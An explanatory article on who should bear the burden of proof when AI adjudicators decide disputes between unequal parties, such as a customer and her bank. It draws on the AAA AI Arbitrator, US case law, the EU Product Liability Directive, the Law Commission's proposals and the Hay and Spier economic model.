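# Who must produce the evidence when an AI system decides a dispute between unequal parties

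## What is a burden of proof, and why does every AI adjudicator have one?

A burden of proof is a rule about who loses when the evidence doesn't settle a dispute. Courts, arbitrators and complaints offices all need one, because many disputes reach them with documents missing or with only two opposite statements, and they must still decide. Organisations have begun to hand part of this work to AI adjudicators, which are AI systems that decide a dispute between two parties or draft the decision for a person to sign. The deployer is the organisation that uses such a system and writes its instructions. The system will apply a burden of proof even if the people who wrote those instructions never thought about one.

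Suppose a customer's statement shows a €900 card payment to an online shop she has never heard of, and she tells her bank that she did not make it. The bank holds the authentication log, which records what check the payment passed (a code, a fingerprint) and when, along with data on the device that approved the payment and where that device was. She has only her own testimony that the card was in her purse, she was at work, and she gave nobody a code. The bank won't refund her, and the dispute goes to an AI adjudicator. The bank is the record holder, the party that controls the files bearing on the disputed fact. The customer is the weaker party, since she lacks access to those files and probably has less money and expertise. Payment law has its own answer to her case, but the basic terms are easier to explain without it.

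### The terms, applied to one payment

"Burden of proof" covers two duties that are separate in practice. One is the production burden, the duty to produce evidence on a point or lose on it. If the bank carries this burden on whether the customer authorised the payment, it loses at once if it files nothing, and nobody needs to weigh her story. If she carries it, she loses unless she files something. How much she must file depends on the rule. Some rules require only an initial showing, which is modest evidence that obliges the other side to answer. A signed statement of where she was that afternoon might be enough. If the rule requires documents, she will probably lose, because the bank has them.

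The persuasion burden matters later, and determines who loses if the adjudicator is still undecided after seeing all the evidence. Suppose the bank does produce its log, which shows that someone approved the payment with the right code, on a phone that first appeared on her account two days earlier. That fits a customer with a new phone and a thief who enrolled his own phone equally well. If the adjudicator can't decide between them, she gets her €900 back only if the bank carries the burden.

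The standard of proof is separate from the burden. It is how probable a fact must be before the adjudicator accepts it, and it changes how much the persuasion burden matters. Let *p* be the probability, on all the evidence, that the customer authorised the payment. Under a "more likely than not" standard, a bank that carries the burden wins when *p* is above 0.5, and a customer who carries it wins when *p* is below 0.5. Those two rules give different results only when *p* is exactly 0.5, so in theory it hardly matters who carries the burden. If the standard rises to 0.75, a bank with the burden needs *p* above 0.75, and a customer with the burden needs *p* below 0.25. Between those values, which is half the range, the side with the burden loses. For any standard *s* of at least 0.5, the burden decides every case in which *p* lies between 1 − *s* and *s*. Nobody computes *p* to two decimals,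 so even at a standard of 0.5 some cases feel like ties, and the burden decides those too.

A presumption is a rule that the adjudicator must treat a fact as true until the other side disproves it. It usually applies once a simpler fact is proved. For example, the adjudicator might presume that a payment made with the right code came from the customer. The bank then has to prove only that the code was used, which takes one line of the log, while the customer has to disprove authorisation without a log. The adjudicator could equally presume that a payment was unauthorised if the customer reports it within a day, and the bank would then have to prove that she made it.

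Last, the default is the outcome an adjudicator reaches on a point when the evidence on it is missing. A default is a fact about how the adjudicator behaves, so it exists even if nobody has adopted a rule, whereas burdens, standards and presumptions are rules that somebody can choose whether to adopt.

### An empty file still gets a decision

Suppose the file contains only her denial and the bank's refusal. The adjudicator can refund the money or refuse. It can also ask for more evidence, which is sensible, but if the deadline passes without a reply, it faces the same choice again. It can split the money, but awarding €450 each is also a default, and it is wrong whichever side's account is true. Or it can report that it cannot determine what happened, in which case the bank keeps the money, just as it would after a refusal.

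An adjudicator that relies on statistics about other customers is still using a rule for deciding without evidence about the disputed payment. It could reason that most people who deny a payment are honest, or that most are not, and decide accordingly. The customer then wins or loses because of how other customers behaved, and somebody had to choose which statistic to use.

If nobody writes the default down, the system can still pick one up from its instructions or its training. The instruction "Decide whether the customer has established fraud" puts the burden on the customer, though it reads like a neutral description of the task. A model trained on past decisions learns what happened to claimants who filed no documents. If most of them lost, the model may repeat that pattern regardless of why they lost.

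The input form is easier to overlook. A form might require the customer to upload "proof of fraud" before she can continue, while making the bank's authentication log optional. Or it might have a yes-or-no field for signs of intrusion on the account, with software that converts a blank into a no. If the bank never looked, the adjudicator would still receive a "no" that favours the bank, and even a perfectly careful model could not detect that nobody had checked.

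### Two instructions and the same evidence

A deployer might plausibly instruct an AI adjudicator to "refund unless the bank shows authorisation" or to "refuse unless the customer shows fraud". Each instruction sounds reasonable on its own.

| What the file contains | "Refund unless the bank shows authorisation" | "Refuse unless the customer shows fraud" |
|---|---|---|
| Her denial, nothing from the bank | Refund | Refusal |
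| Her denial, and a log with the right code from a phone enrolled two days earlier | Refund | Refusal |
| Her denial, and a log with her fingerprint on the phone she has used for three years | Refusal | Refusal |
| Her denial, a log that places the phone in another country, and her employer's record of her at work that hour | Refund | Refund |

The facts in each row are identical, so the wording alone accounts for the different outcomes in the two files with little evidence. The wording has no effect when the evidence is good, so a deployer who tests either instruction only on clear cases will see correct answers every time and won't discover that the wording matters.

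The two instructions also differ in what has to be proved. Suppose the shop charged the customer's card twice by mistake. She did not authorise the second payment, but there was no fraud. Under "refuse unless the customer shows fraud", she loses even if she proves everything that happened. The word "shows" also sets no standard of proof, so the model supplies that too. A deployer's instructions assign a burden of proof even when they don't mention one.

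### Who runs the adjudicator

The same default means different things depending on who set it. A neutral AI adjudicator belongs to an outside body with no financial stake in the result. That body can still choose the wrong default, but it gains nothing directly from the error.

When a bank uses its own AI system to judge claims against it, the bank writes the instructions, holds the log, and keeps the €900 whenever the default is refusal. A team can set that default in good faith. Under pressure to stop false claims, it writes "refuse unless", tests it on obvious scams, sees it work, and moves on. The customer did not choose the system and probably never sees the instruction.

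Some AI systems draft decisions for a human to sign, and the draft already contains the default. "The customer has not shown that the payment was fraudulent" looks like a finding about the evidence, but often it applies a rule about missing evidence, and the person who signs has to notice that. A neutral outside body can also use an AI to draft its decisions, as in the best-documented example.

### The AI Arbitrator of the American Arbitration Association

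The American Arbitration Association is a not-for-profit body that administers arbitration, a private procedure in which a person outside the courts decides a dispute by issuing an award. In November 2025 it launched what the law firm Mayer Brown, in *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025), called the first AI arbitrator for use by a major arbitral institution. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025), it trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards, refined it with examples labelled by experts, and gave it a structured library of legal prompts. It evaluated the system against completed cases before launch. The association's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026) gives the benchmark as parity with human arbitrators, not theoretical perfection.

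The American Arbitration Association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, describes a workflow that both parties must opt into. They file position statements, evidence and legal authority, then check and correct the AI's summaries of this material. The AI then writes up the case, the positions, the key issues and a timeline, and the parties may comment on these for the human arbitrator. Next, the AI summarises the key issues and the human arbitrator edits the summary. The AI analyses the issues, the human gives feedback, and the AI drafts an award, which the human revises as needed and issues. The parties take no part in these later steps and never see the issue analysis or the draft award.

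The association says on that page that the AI does not decide cases on its own, but under its rules, parties who choose the process consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, which the human then reviews, revises as needed and finalises. The system therefore drafts the decision, which is enough to make it an AI adjudicator.

Accounts from mid-2026 conflict on which disputes it takes. In May the law firm Quinn Emanuel, in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), gave construction disputes only, with expansion expected later in the year. The association itself still gave construction only on 17 July, in *AI Arbitration Explained*. But its product page now offers the system for "commercial and construction cases" and lists an announcement of the commercial launch. So the system has moved beyond construction, most likely after mid-July 2026. It remains confined to two parties and to documents, with no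 hearing and no witnesses. (The customer with the €900 payment would not end up here in any case, since filing a claim costs $2,500.)

Quinn Emanuel reported that, as of March 2026, the system had not produced an award, partly because both sides must agree to use it. The association's headline figures are 20–25% faster resolution and savings of 35% or more. They date back at least to October 2025, before the launch, when its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* attributed them to early testing. These figures don't show how the system handles a gap in the evidence.

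### What its rules contain on missing evidence

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February 2026, set no burden or standard of proof. They do not provide a procedure for making a party hand over documents, or address what the AI or the human may conclude from a party's silence. The original version, *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), had the same gaps.

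The AI and the human arbitrator consider only what the parties submit, so neither looks for the missing log. The case proceeds even if a party files nothing, unless that party is the claimant (the party who brought the case) and there is no counterclaim, in which case the association closes it. This works as a small burden of production, because a claimant who files nothing gets nothing and forfeits the $2,500. The rules set no matching consequence for a respondent who files nothing, so the AI could draft an award for the claimant based on the claimant's papers alone, or a refusal because those papers prove too little.

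This isn't necessarily a defect. Under the rules, the association or the human arbitrator decides what to do where the text gives no answer, and the law that governs the contract will usually supply a burden. An arbitrator who knows that law can fill the gap case by case. But the AI writes the first draft, so the arbitrator starts with a text that already contains some default. That default may come from the prompts, which the association describes in *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* as carefully engineered, and a careful prompt could well state the right burden. The default may also come from the 1,500 awards, in which case testing against completed cases would reward the AI for repeating whatever past arbitrators did with gaps. That is fine if they were right and the new cases resemble the old ones, but less clearly so in a commercial dispute where one side holds all the records.

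Suppose a builder claims payment for three weeks of delay, and the site owner does not file the site's access log, which the owner controls. The AI accurately summarises every document the two sides did file, and both sides confirm the summaries. The missing log does not come up in that check unless the builder thinks to mention it. The AI then concludes that the builder has not established the delay. The builder first learns of this from the final award, and under the American Arbitration Association's rules can then ask only for the correction of clerical, typographical or calculation errors.

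That leaves the human arbitrator, who may rewrite any part of the draft and whom the American Arbitration Association makes responsible for catching its deficiencies. How well this works depends on how visible the deficiency is. The legal news service Law360, in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, reported a Canadian decision that set aside an arbitral award for overreliance on AI, and asked how anyone could detect such reliance without glaring signs like invented citations. A misplaced burden of proof gives no such sign. An arbitrator who checks the sentence "The builder has not established the delay" against the documents may find that it is true. To catch the problem, the arbitrator has to ask who should have filed the access log.

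## When does the law move the burden to the party that holds the records?

Courts have dealt with missing records for centuries, and they start from the rule that whoever makes a claim must prove it. A builder who wants payment for three weeks of delay has to prove the delay, and if he can't, the site owner keeps the money. The usual justification is that the claimant is asking the court to change how things stand, so he should supply the reason. The rule also protects people from having to disprove every accusation against them.

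The ordinary rule requires the party who wants to change how things stand to prove its case, so it favors whoever got hold of the money first. If a shop sends an invoice and the customer refuses to pay, the shop has to sue and prove the debt. If the shop has already charged her card, she has to ask for the money back, and the rule makes her the claimant even though the dispute is the same. Banks, platforms and benefit agencies can often debit, withhold or suspend first and hear complaints later, which leaves the burden of proof on the person complaining.

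### Proof that only one side can give

The ordinary rule fails when the claimant has no way to get the evidence. Lawyers call proof this hard to obtain *probatio diabolica*, Latin for "devil's proof". For example, suppose a company has patented a process for making a dye, and a rival starts selling the same dye. The patent covers only that process, and the rival may have used another. Nobody can tell from the dye how the rival made it, and the only evidence is inside the rival's factory. If the patent holder has to prove which process the rival used, the patent is close to worthless.

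When a patent holder accuses a rival of using its patented process, a court can presume that the rival used it and let the rival prove otherwise, or leave the burden where it is and order the rival to open its production records. Article 34 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, requires member states to provide for the presumption in at least one of two situations: the product is new, or the rival probably used the process and the patent holder could not determine through reasonable efforts which process was used.

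Giving a party access to the records helps only if that party can understand them and the holder hands over the complete file. Shifting the burden of proof through a presumption requires neither, but it also works against a rival who honestly used another process and kept poor notes. Many disagreements among judges and legislators in this area are over which of the two approaches to use.

The customer who denies the €900 payment has trouble proving her case because the bank holds the phone's location data. She might well prove a negative with those data, so the problem isn't quite the impossibility of proving a negative, as people sometimes describe it.

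### Facts that only the other side knows

Under an American legal doctrine, fairness ordinarily spares a litigant from having to prove "facts peculiarly within the knowledge of his adversary". The leading modern decision on the doctrine, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), quotes those words from a 1957 case about a railroad's charges to the government. Taken literally, the doctrine would settle most disputes in which one side holds the logs, because that side would carry the burden on whatever the logs show. The record holder can also usually produce the file more cheaply, which is an economic reason to give it the burden.

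Courts don't always apply the rule that the party with better access to the facts must prove them. As early as 1832 the Supreme Court called the rule "far from being universal", and the treatise *McCormick on Evidence* points out that litigants very often have to prove matters on which the other side has better access to the proof. For example, someone who sues a driver after a crash has to prove what the driver was doing, even though the driver is the one who knows.

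The word "peculiarly" also narrows the doctrine. In 2015 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit took it to mean "exclusive" in an admiralty case summarised by the Wisconsin Law Journal (2015). The court refused to shift the burden to a company, Plano, that had no information on the disputed point. So being large or well organised isn't enough to put the burden on a party. An online shop that never sees the bank's authentication log is not the record holder on authentication. If the builder kept his own daily site diary, a court might well decide that the delay was not peculiarly within the owner's knowledge, even if the owner's access log is the better record.

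When a court shifts the burden to the party that holds the records, it normally does so only for one fact in the claim. The U.S. Supreme Court has called it extremely rare for a decision to put the entire burden of persuasion on the opposing party from the outset. Shifts are more common for exceptions, where a party who claims an exemption often has to prove that it applies.

### Schaffer v. Weast

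Brian Schaffer had learning disabilities and speech-language impairments. The federal Individuals with Disabilities Education Act requires school districts to write an individual education plan for each disabled child, and parents who find the plan inadequate can demand a hearing. The public schools of Montgomery County, Maryland, offered Brian a place at either of two middle schools. His parents wanted smaller classes and more intensive services, so they enrolled him in a private school and sought to have the district pay for it. Congress had not specified who bore the burden of persuasion at the hearing.

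The case then showed unusually clearly how that burden can decide an outcome. The hearing lasted three days, with ten witnesses and more than fifty exhibits. The administrative judge found the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden, and ruled for the district. A federal court then held that the district bore it and sent the case back. The administrative judge reconsidered, found the evidence exactly balanced, and ruled for the parents.

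The U.S. Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents by six votes to two. Justice O'Connor, writing for the majority, applied the ordinary rule because the statute did not assign the burden. She called the peculiar-knowledge doctrine the parents' most plausible argument, but answered that Congress had already dealt with the school's advantage. Parents could examine every record the school held on their child. If they disagreed with the school's evaluation, they could get an independent one at public expense, from an expert able to review the school's material. The district had to answer the complaint in writing, explain its reasoning and the options it had rejected, and disclose before the hearing the evaluations it meant to rely on. Parents who won could recover their lawyers' fees. She concluded that these protections left the school with no unique informational advantage.

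O'Connor also doubted that the burden would often matter, since the evidence is exactly balanced in very few cases. Putting the burden on schools might make them spend more on preparing their plans and presenting evidence. But a hearing already cost a school roughly $8,000 to $12,000, and she found nothing in the statute showing that Congress wanted extra money spent this way instead of on teaching.

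Justice Ginsburg, in dissent, thought that access to the file was not enough. A district knows all the facilities in the area, has experience with similar children, and has more control over the most persuasive witnesses, the people who have worked with the child. Most parents lack that knowledge and the sophistication to mount an effective case. She also argued that, regardless of who has the information, the district should have to show that its plan is suitable because the statute obliges it to provide a suitable education. Otherwise, a district under budget pressure will favour cheap plans, knowing that parents will struggle to challenge them.

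Her evidence for that was that the district offered Brian the services his parents had wanted only after the lower court put the burden on the district. This is suggestive, but it involves only one child, and his options had also changed because the district was by then placing him in a high school. Justice Breyer, also dissenting, would have let the states decide who bears the burden. States already had different rules, and he saw no sign that the differences had done any harm.

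O'Connor's reasoning supports leaving the burden on the weaker party only when that party can see the records, get an expert to read them, and learn the other side's reasons before the hearing. The bank customer has none of these protections unless another law provides them. A deployer that cites *Schaffer* for the ordinary rule but keeps its logs to itself ignores the protections that made the rule fair. The decision also covers only the burden of persuasion, because both sides agreed that the burden of production was not at issue, so it offers no guidance for cases where a school files nothing.

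### Tools between the ordinary rule and a full reversal

Courts can also help a claimant without reversing the burden. The tools differ in how much the record holder has to do to avoid losing.

The mildest such rule is *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". It lets a court infer negligence from the accident itself if that kind of accident rarely happens without negligence and the defendant controlled whatever caused it. In the English case *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not show what anyone in the warehouse had done wrong. The court held that he didn't need to, because barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless someone has been careless, and the barrel was in the warehouse owner's control.

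In most American states, a jury may infer negligence from the accident alone but doesn't have to, so even a defendant who offers no evidence can win. The claimant bears the burden of persuasion throughout. The same kind of inference can apply in a payment dispute. If a statement shows the same shop charging the same amount twice within one second, the duplicate is itself evidence of an error, even without a log.

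*Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981) goes further by requiring the record holder to answer. Joyce Burdine sued a state agency for sex discrimination after it passed her over for a supervisor's job and later dismissed her. An employer's reasons for such decisions are in its own files and its managers' heads. A claimant therefore initially has to show only, roughly, that she was qualified for an available job and that the employer rejected her in circumstances that suggest discrimination. The court then presumes discrimination and rules for her if the employer gives no reason for its decision.

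The employer rebuts the presumption by producing evidence of a legitimate reason, clear enough for the claimant to contest. The appeals court had also required the employer to prove that this was the true reason, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. Once the employer has produced its evidence, the claimant must prove that the reason was a pretext. She bears the burden of persuasion throughout.

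The plaintiff now has a specific reason to rebut. This helps her little if the record holder can easily come up with a plausible reason, and a company with a language model can write a fluent explanation for any refusal in seconds. *Burdine* limits this problem somewhat, because the employer must submit admissible evidence and cannot rely on its lawyer's argument.

*Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946) deals with records that an employer should have kept but didn't. Workers at a Michigan pottery claimed pay for working time that the company's method of calculating hours left out. American wage law requires employers to record hours, and workers seldom keep records of their own. The Supreme Court left the workers with the burden of proving that they had done unpaid work, but let them prove the amount with evidence that supports a "just and reasonable inference", such as testimony about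 a typical shift.

The employer must then prove the precise hours or show that the inference is unreasonable. If it does neither, the court may award an approximate sum, and the employer cannot object to imprecision caused by its own poor records. The Court applied the rule again in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), where meat-packing workers used average times from videotaped observations to estimate how long they spent putting on protective gear.

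*Mt. Clemens* is more useful than *Burdine* for disputes over logs because it removes the advantage of not keeping them. Under the ordinary rule, an employer with no records is better off than one whose good records show unpaid hours. But *Mt. Clemens* applies only where the law requires the employer to keep the records, and although it relaxes the proof of how much work went unpaid, the employee must still prove that some did.

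### The EU Product Liability Directive, step by step

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, combines several of these ideas. It governs compensation for damage from defective products, including software. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, so no court has decided a case under it.

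Suppose a home battery catches fire and burns down a garage with a car inside. The battery's software had learned when to charge from the household's habits. The owner is left with ash, while the manufacturer has the temperature and charging data that the battery uploaded every minute.

The ordinary rule in Article 10(1) still applies first, so the owner must prove that the battery was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. She does not have to prove carelessness, because this liability does not depend on fault.

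To obtain the manufacturer's data, she must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. A fire brigade report that the fire started at the battery, with photographs, would probably be enough, though national courts will have to decide what "plausible" means.

If she then asks, the manufacturer must disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it must consider trade secrets and other confidential information. It can still order disclosure of a document that contains a trade secret, but restrict who sees it or allow a redacted version. The manufacturer can also ask for her evidence if it shows that its defence requires it.

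EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2024) reproduces the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. Under recital 42, the manufacturer may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it has. The court can also require it to present complex digital evidence in an accessible and understandable way. This partly addresses Ginsburg's worry about parents who can see the file but can't use it.

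A court can usually choose whether to draw an adverse inference, but if the manufacturer fails to disclose, the court must presume that the battery was defective. According to Recital 46, the presumption is meant as an incentive to comply.

This presumption covers only the defect, so the owner still has to prove that the defect caused the fire. Article 10(3) may help her, because the court presumes the causal link once the claimant has established that the product is defective and that the damage is of a kind that typically goes with that defect. But the text does not make clear whether a presumed defect counts as an established one.

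Another gap is that a manufacturer that logged nothing has nothing to disclose. The Directive partly fills this gap by separately presuming a defect in any product that breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the damage in question. Under Recital 46, this includes products without the logging functions that EU or national law requires. The result resembles *Mt. Clemens*, and likewise applies only if some law already required the log. The court also presumes a defect when a product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use, as in the recital's example of a glass bottle that explodes. This is close to *res ipsa loquitur*, except that the court must draw the conclusion.

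Suppose the manufacturer hands over everything, but the records don't help the owner. The temperatures look normal until the last minute, and the charging decisions came from a learned model that nobody can easily explain. Article 10(4) then requires the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both if they are excessively difficult for her to prove, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and if she shows that whatever she cannot fully prove is likely. According to recital 48, she must argue that these difficulties exist but need not prove them. She also need not explain the AI system's specific characteristics or how they make the causal link harder to establish.

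How much this helps depends on the national standard of proof. According to the same recital, national law often requires a high degree of probability. If a court normally requires 90% certainty, a claimant who shows a 60% probability loses under the ordinary rule but can win the presumption under Article 10(4). In a country where the civil standard is "more likely than not", such as Ireland, that claimant would have won anyway. There the presumption adds little unless courts read "likely" as below 50%, and the Directive gives no figure.

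The manufacturer can rebut every one of these presumptions. It might show from its data that the battery was still cool when the wall behind it was already burning. It can also dispute that the claimant's difficulties are excessive. The presumptions are meant to help claimants while "avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof" (recital 48). The claimant does start with the burden, but once a presumption applies, a manufacturer that cannot rebut it loses on the point, just as it would under a reversed burden.

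### The losses it leaves out

The owner can recover for the garage, and for the car unless she used it exclusively for work, but not for the battery. The European Union's Directive provides compensation for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property other than the defective product itself, and for the loss of data not used professionally. Under Recital 24, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves.

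That excludes most of the harm an AI adjudicator's mistakes are likely to cause. The system is a product and its developer counts as a manufacturer, but a wrongly refused €900 refund is pure economic loss, and so, usually, is a denied insurance claim, a suspended seller account or a benefit cut. A customer who has only lost €900 therefore cannot ask for disclosure. A person who falls ill after a false accusation of fraud might have a claim if the illness is medically recognised, and could then ask for disclosure.

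The procedure is also for national courts, so a bank's complaints department does not have to follow it. A deployer could still use the Directive as a model for disputes like the customer's.

### The AI Liability Directive and the argument over reviving it

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have narrowed this gap. A draft text from the Council of the EU describes it as setting common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims for damage from AI systems. National law would still have decided which losses count, so the proposal did not itself rule out economic loss or discrimination.

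Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence, and a refusal would have created a presumption that the defendant had breached its duty of care. A claimant who showed fault could also, under certain conditions, have relied on a presumption that the fault had caused the system's output. Fault is harder to prove than a defect, so this route would have been narrower than the battery owner's, but it would have covered losses that she cannot claim.

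The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist parties supporting Commission president Ursula von der Leyen disagreed about bringing it back during a European Parliament debate in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese member of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people readily hold the manufacturer liable, and wanted a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, its general law on AI systems.

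In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) reported a similar view from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, who has repeatedly called the AI Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous AI agents. The split does not follow party lines exactly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, told Jahangir that the members who see gaps in the law include Axel Voss of the German centre-right.

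The Product Liability Directive already covers an exploding charger and, because software now counts as a product, an AI system that burns down a garage. The withdrawn proposal would have helped people with other losses, such as lost money or discrimination. The AI Act sets duties for AI companies and gives regulators the power to enforce them, but it gives a person who has lost money no claim for damages and does not shift the burden in a civil court. It may still help indirectly, because it requires the makers of high-risk systems to build in logging, without which there would be no log to disclose. But a log does not help a customer who has no right to see it, and parts of the Act are not yet in force.

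### The proposal for England and Wales

The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, is reviewing the product liability rules there, which date from 1987. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) asked, among other things, whether the definition of a product should widen to include software. On 8 October 2026, the Commission provisionally concluded that it should, and that it should also cover AI systems. The Law Commission's *Product liability* also proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties. It notes that the few reported cases suggest claimants face significant hurdles in proving defect and causation, particularly in complex technical disputes.

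English civil courts already use the "more likely than not" standard, so a copy of Article 10(4) might change little there. Sharing the risk could change more, depending on its form. For example, in a proportional scheme, a claimant who shows a 40% chance that a defect caused a £10,000 loss would recover £4,000, where the ordinary rule would give her nothing. The word "exceptional" suggests that the Law Commission does not expect courts to share the risk often.

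Industry can object that a presumption makes manufacturers pay for products that were not defective, merely because the technology was complicated. The cost would fall mainly on companies with new products, which courts find harder to understand, and insurers would charge them more. But a manufacturer can rebut the presumption with its design files, test results and logs. The Law Commission also says its proposals would benefit business, because clearer rules make the risk of liability easier to manage.

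The reply is convincing when such records exist and people can interpret them. It is weaker for a learned model whose maker cannot explain its behaviour, because the maker might be unable to rebut the presumption even if the product was sound. The maker arguably should still bear the loss from this uncertainty, since it chose the technology and earns money from it. But the peculiar-knowledge doctrine does not support that argument, because nobody, including the maker, knows why the model behaved as it did.

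The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final report late that year, so any new statute is some way off. In its October 2026 budget, the British government also promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. That work will build on the same review, according to *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026).

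### The tools compared

Most of these tools require the weaker party to provide something before the record holder has to act, even if it is only a plausible account with a fire brigade report attached.

| Tool | What triggers it | What shifts | How the record holder answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to records (*Schaffer*) | A statute gives the weaker party the file and help in reading it | Nothing; the claimant keeps the burden | By handing over the file |
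| *Res ipsa loquitur* (*Byrne v. Boadle*) | An accident that rarely happens without negligence, with the cause in the defendant's control | No burden; the court may infer negligence | With another explanation or evidence of care |
| *Burdine* | An initial showing of discrimination | The production burden only | With evidence of a specific, legitimate reason |
| *Mt. Clemens* | The employer kept no proper records, and the worker proves some unpaid work | The production burden on the amount, after a reasonable estimate | With the precise hours, or evidence that the estimate is unreasonable |
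| Peculiar-knowledge doctrine | Only the other side knows the fact, and the claimant has no other route to it | The burden on that fact, if the court agrees | By proving the fact, or by showing that the knowledge is not exclusive |
| Directive: failure to disclose | A plausible claim, a request for evidence, and no disclosure | The court must presume a defect | By proving that the product was not defective |
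| Directive: safety breach or obvious malfunction | Proof of the breach, or proof that the malfunction caused the damage | The court must presume a defect | By proving that the product was not defective |
| Directive: typical damage | An established defect, and damage of a kind that typically follows from it | The court must presume the causal link | By proving another cause |
| Directive: excessive difficulty | Excessive difficulty despite disclosure, and a likely defect or causal link | The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both | By contesting the difficulty or disproving the presumed fact |
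| Law Commission proposal | Exceptional evidential difficulties | A presumption of defect and a sharing of risk, both provisional | By rebutting the presumption |

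## What does economic theory say about who should produce evidence?

Judges and legislators usually defend these tools as fair, while economists look for the rule that minimizes the sum of spending on proof and harm from wrong decisions. The simplest model, in Hay and Spier's *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (1997), deals only with the production burden.

### The Hay and Spier model

Hay and Spier consider two parties who disagree about one fact, such as whether the customer authorised the €900 payment. They assume that evidence exists that settles the fact with whatever certainty the court requires. Both parties can get this evidence and know what it shows, but the court doesn't know what it shows. Neither party can file only part of the evidence, so the court sees all of it or none. Filing it costs each party less than the amount at stake, though the cost may differ between them.

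Suppose the customer carries the burden of proof. If the evidence supports her, she files it, because she would otherwise lose. If it supports the bank, she has no reason to pay to produce it. The bank files nothing in either case, because it has no need to spend money on favourable evidence when it wins without it, and unfavourable evidence can only hurt its case. When the bank carries the burden, the roles are reversed.

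| Who carries the burden | Her claim is true | Her claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | She files the evidence and wins | Nobody files, and the bank wins |
| Bank | Nobody files, and she wins | The bank files the evidence and wins |

The right side wins in all four cases, so under these assumptions the burden has no effect on accuracy. It affects only who pays for proof, and how often. The customer pays only when her claim is true, and the bank only when it is false. Let *p* now be the probability that her claim is true, judged before anyone files evidence. (In the first section *p* was the probability that she did authorise the payment.) The claimant should carry the burden if

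*p* × (claimant's cost of proof) < (1 − *p*) × (respondent's cost of proof).

Suppose 30% of such claims are true, proof costs the customer €200, and the bank can pull its log for €5. If the customer carries the burden, the expected cost per dispute is 0.3 × €200 = €60. If the bank carries it, the expected cost is 0.7 × €5 = €3.50. The bank should therefore produce the evidence, even though most of the claims are false. To shift the burden to the customer by pointing to false claims, the bank would have to show that they make up more than 200/205, or about 97.6%, of all claims.

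The same formula can explain why claimants usually carry the burden in court. Hay and Spier give an example in which proof costs the claimant 50% more than the respondent and 90% of people obey the law. The claimant should then carry the burden unless the facts the court already knows are at least six times as likely after a breach as after lawful conduct. A surgical tool left inside a patient would meet that threshold, but a failed operation probably would not. In the bank example, the cost ratio is forty to one instead of 1.5 to one, so the bank should carry the burden even if there is a fairly strong suspicion that the customer is lying.

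The formula doesn't favour weaker parties as such. Hay and Spier use it to explain why American taxpayers, who have the financial records, carry the burden of proof against the tax authority in tax court. They also use it to explain why a debtor who says he has paid must prove it, since he can keep a receipt.

### Why a right to the documents doesn't close the gap

Even with a right to demand the log, the customer could face a higher cost of proof than the bank. Hay and Spier argue that this cost includes demanding and searching documents. The bank knows which file matters, but the customer doesn't, and she has no reason to believe the bank when it says a file contains nothing useful. So she may sensibly ask for every file, search them all and find nothing. Her €200 could all go on a formal request and an hour with someone who can read device identifiers.

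How much a right of access helps is an empirical question. Hay notes in *Allocating the Burden of Proof* (1997) that it depends on whether a party can in practice hide the important document among many others. A customer can prove a claim more easily if the bank must send one labelled page than if it may send 4,000 lines of raw log.

The adjudicator could also fetch the evidence itself. Hay and Spier point out that an investigating court pays in every case, because it can't know in advance what the evidence shows, while a party with the burden pays only when the evidence is favourable. That is normally a reason to leave the work to the parties. But if an AI adjudicator can query the bank's log for €1, each dispute costs €1, compared with €3.50 when the bank carries the burden. Having the adjudicator fetch the evidence would suit a bank's own system well, since the log is already on the bank's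 computers.

### The burden and the standard of proof are separate choices

The standard of proof does not settle who must produce evidence. Even when a claim must be more likely than not, the claimant does not automatically lose on an empty file, because the court can draw conclusions from the fact that neither side produced evidence. Hay and Spier give an example in which both sides have an undisputed video of the event, know what is on it, and expect the court to rule for the claimant if nobody plays it. When nobody plays it, the court can conclude that the video supports the claimant, because otherwise the respondent would have played it. That conclusion holds whether the standard is 1% or 99%. If both sides had instead expected the respondent to win on an empty file, the court could conclude that the unplayed video supports the respondent.

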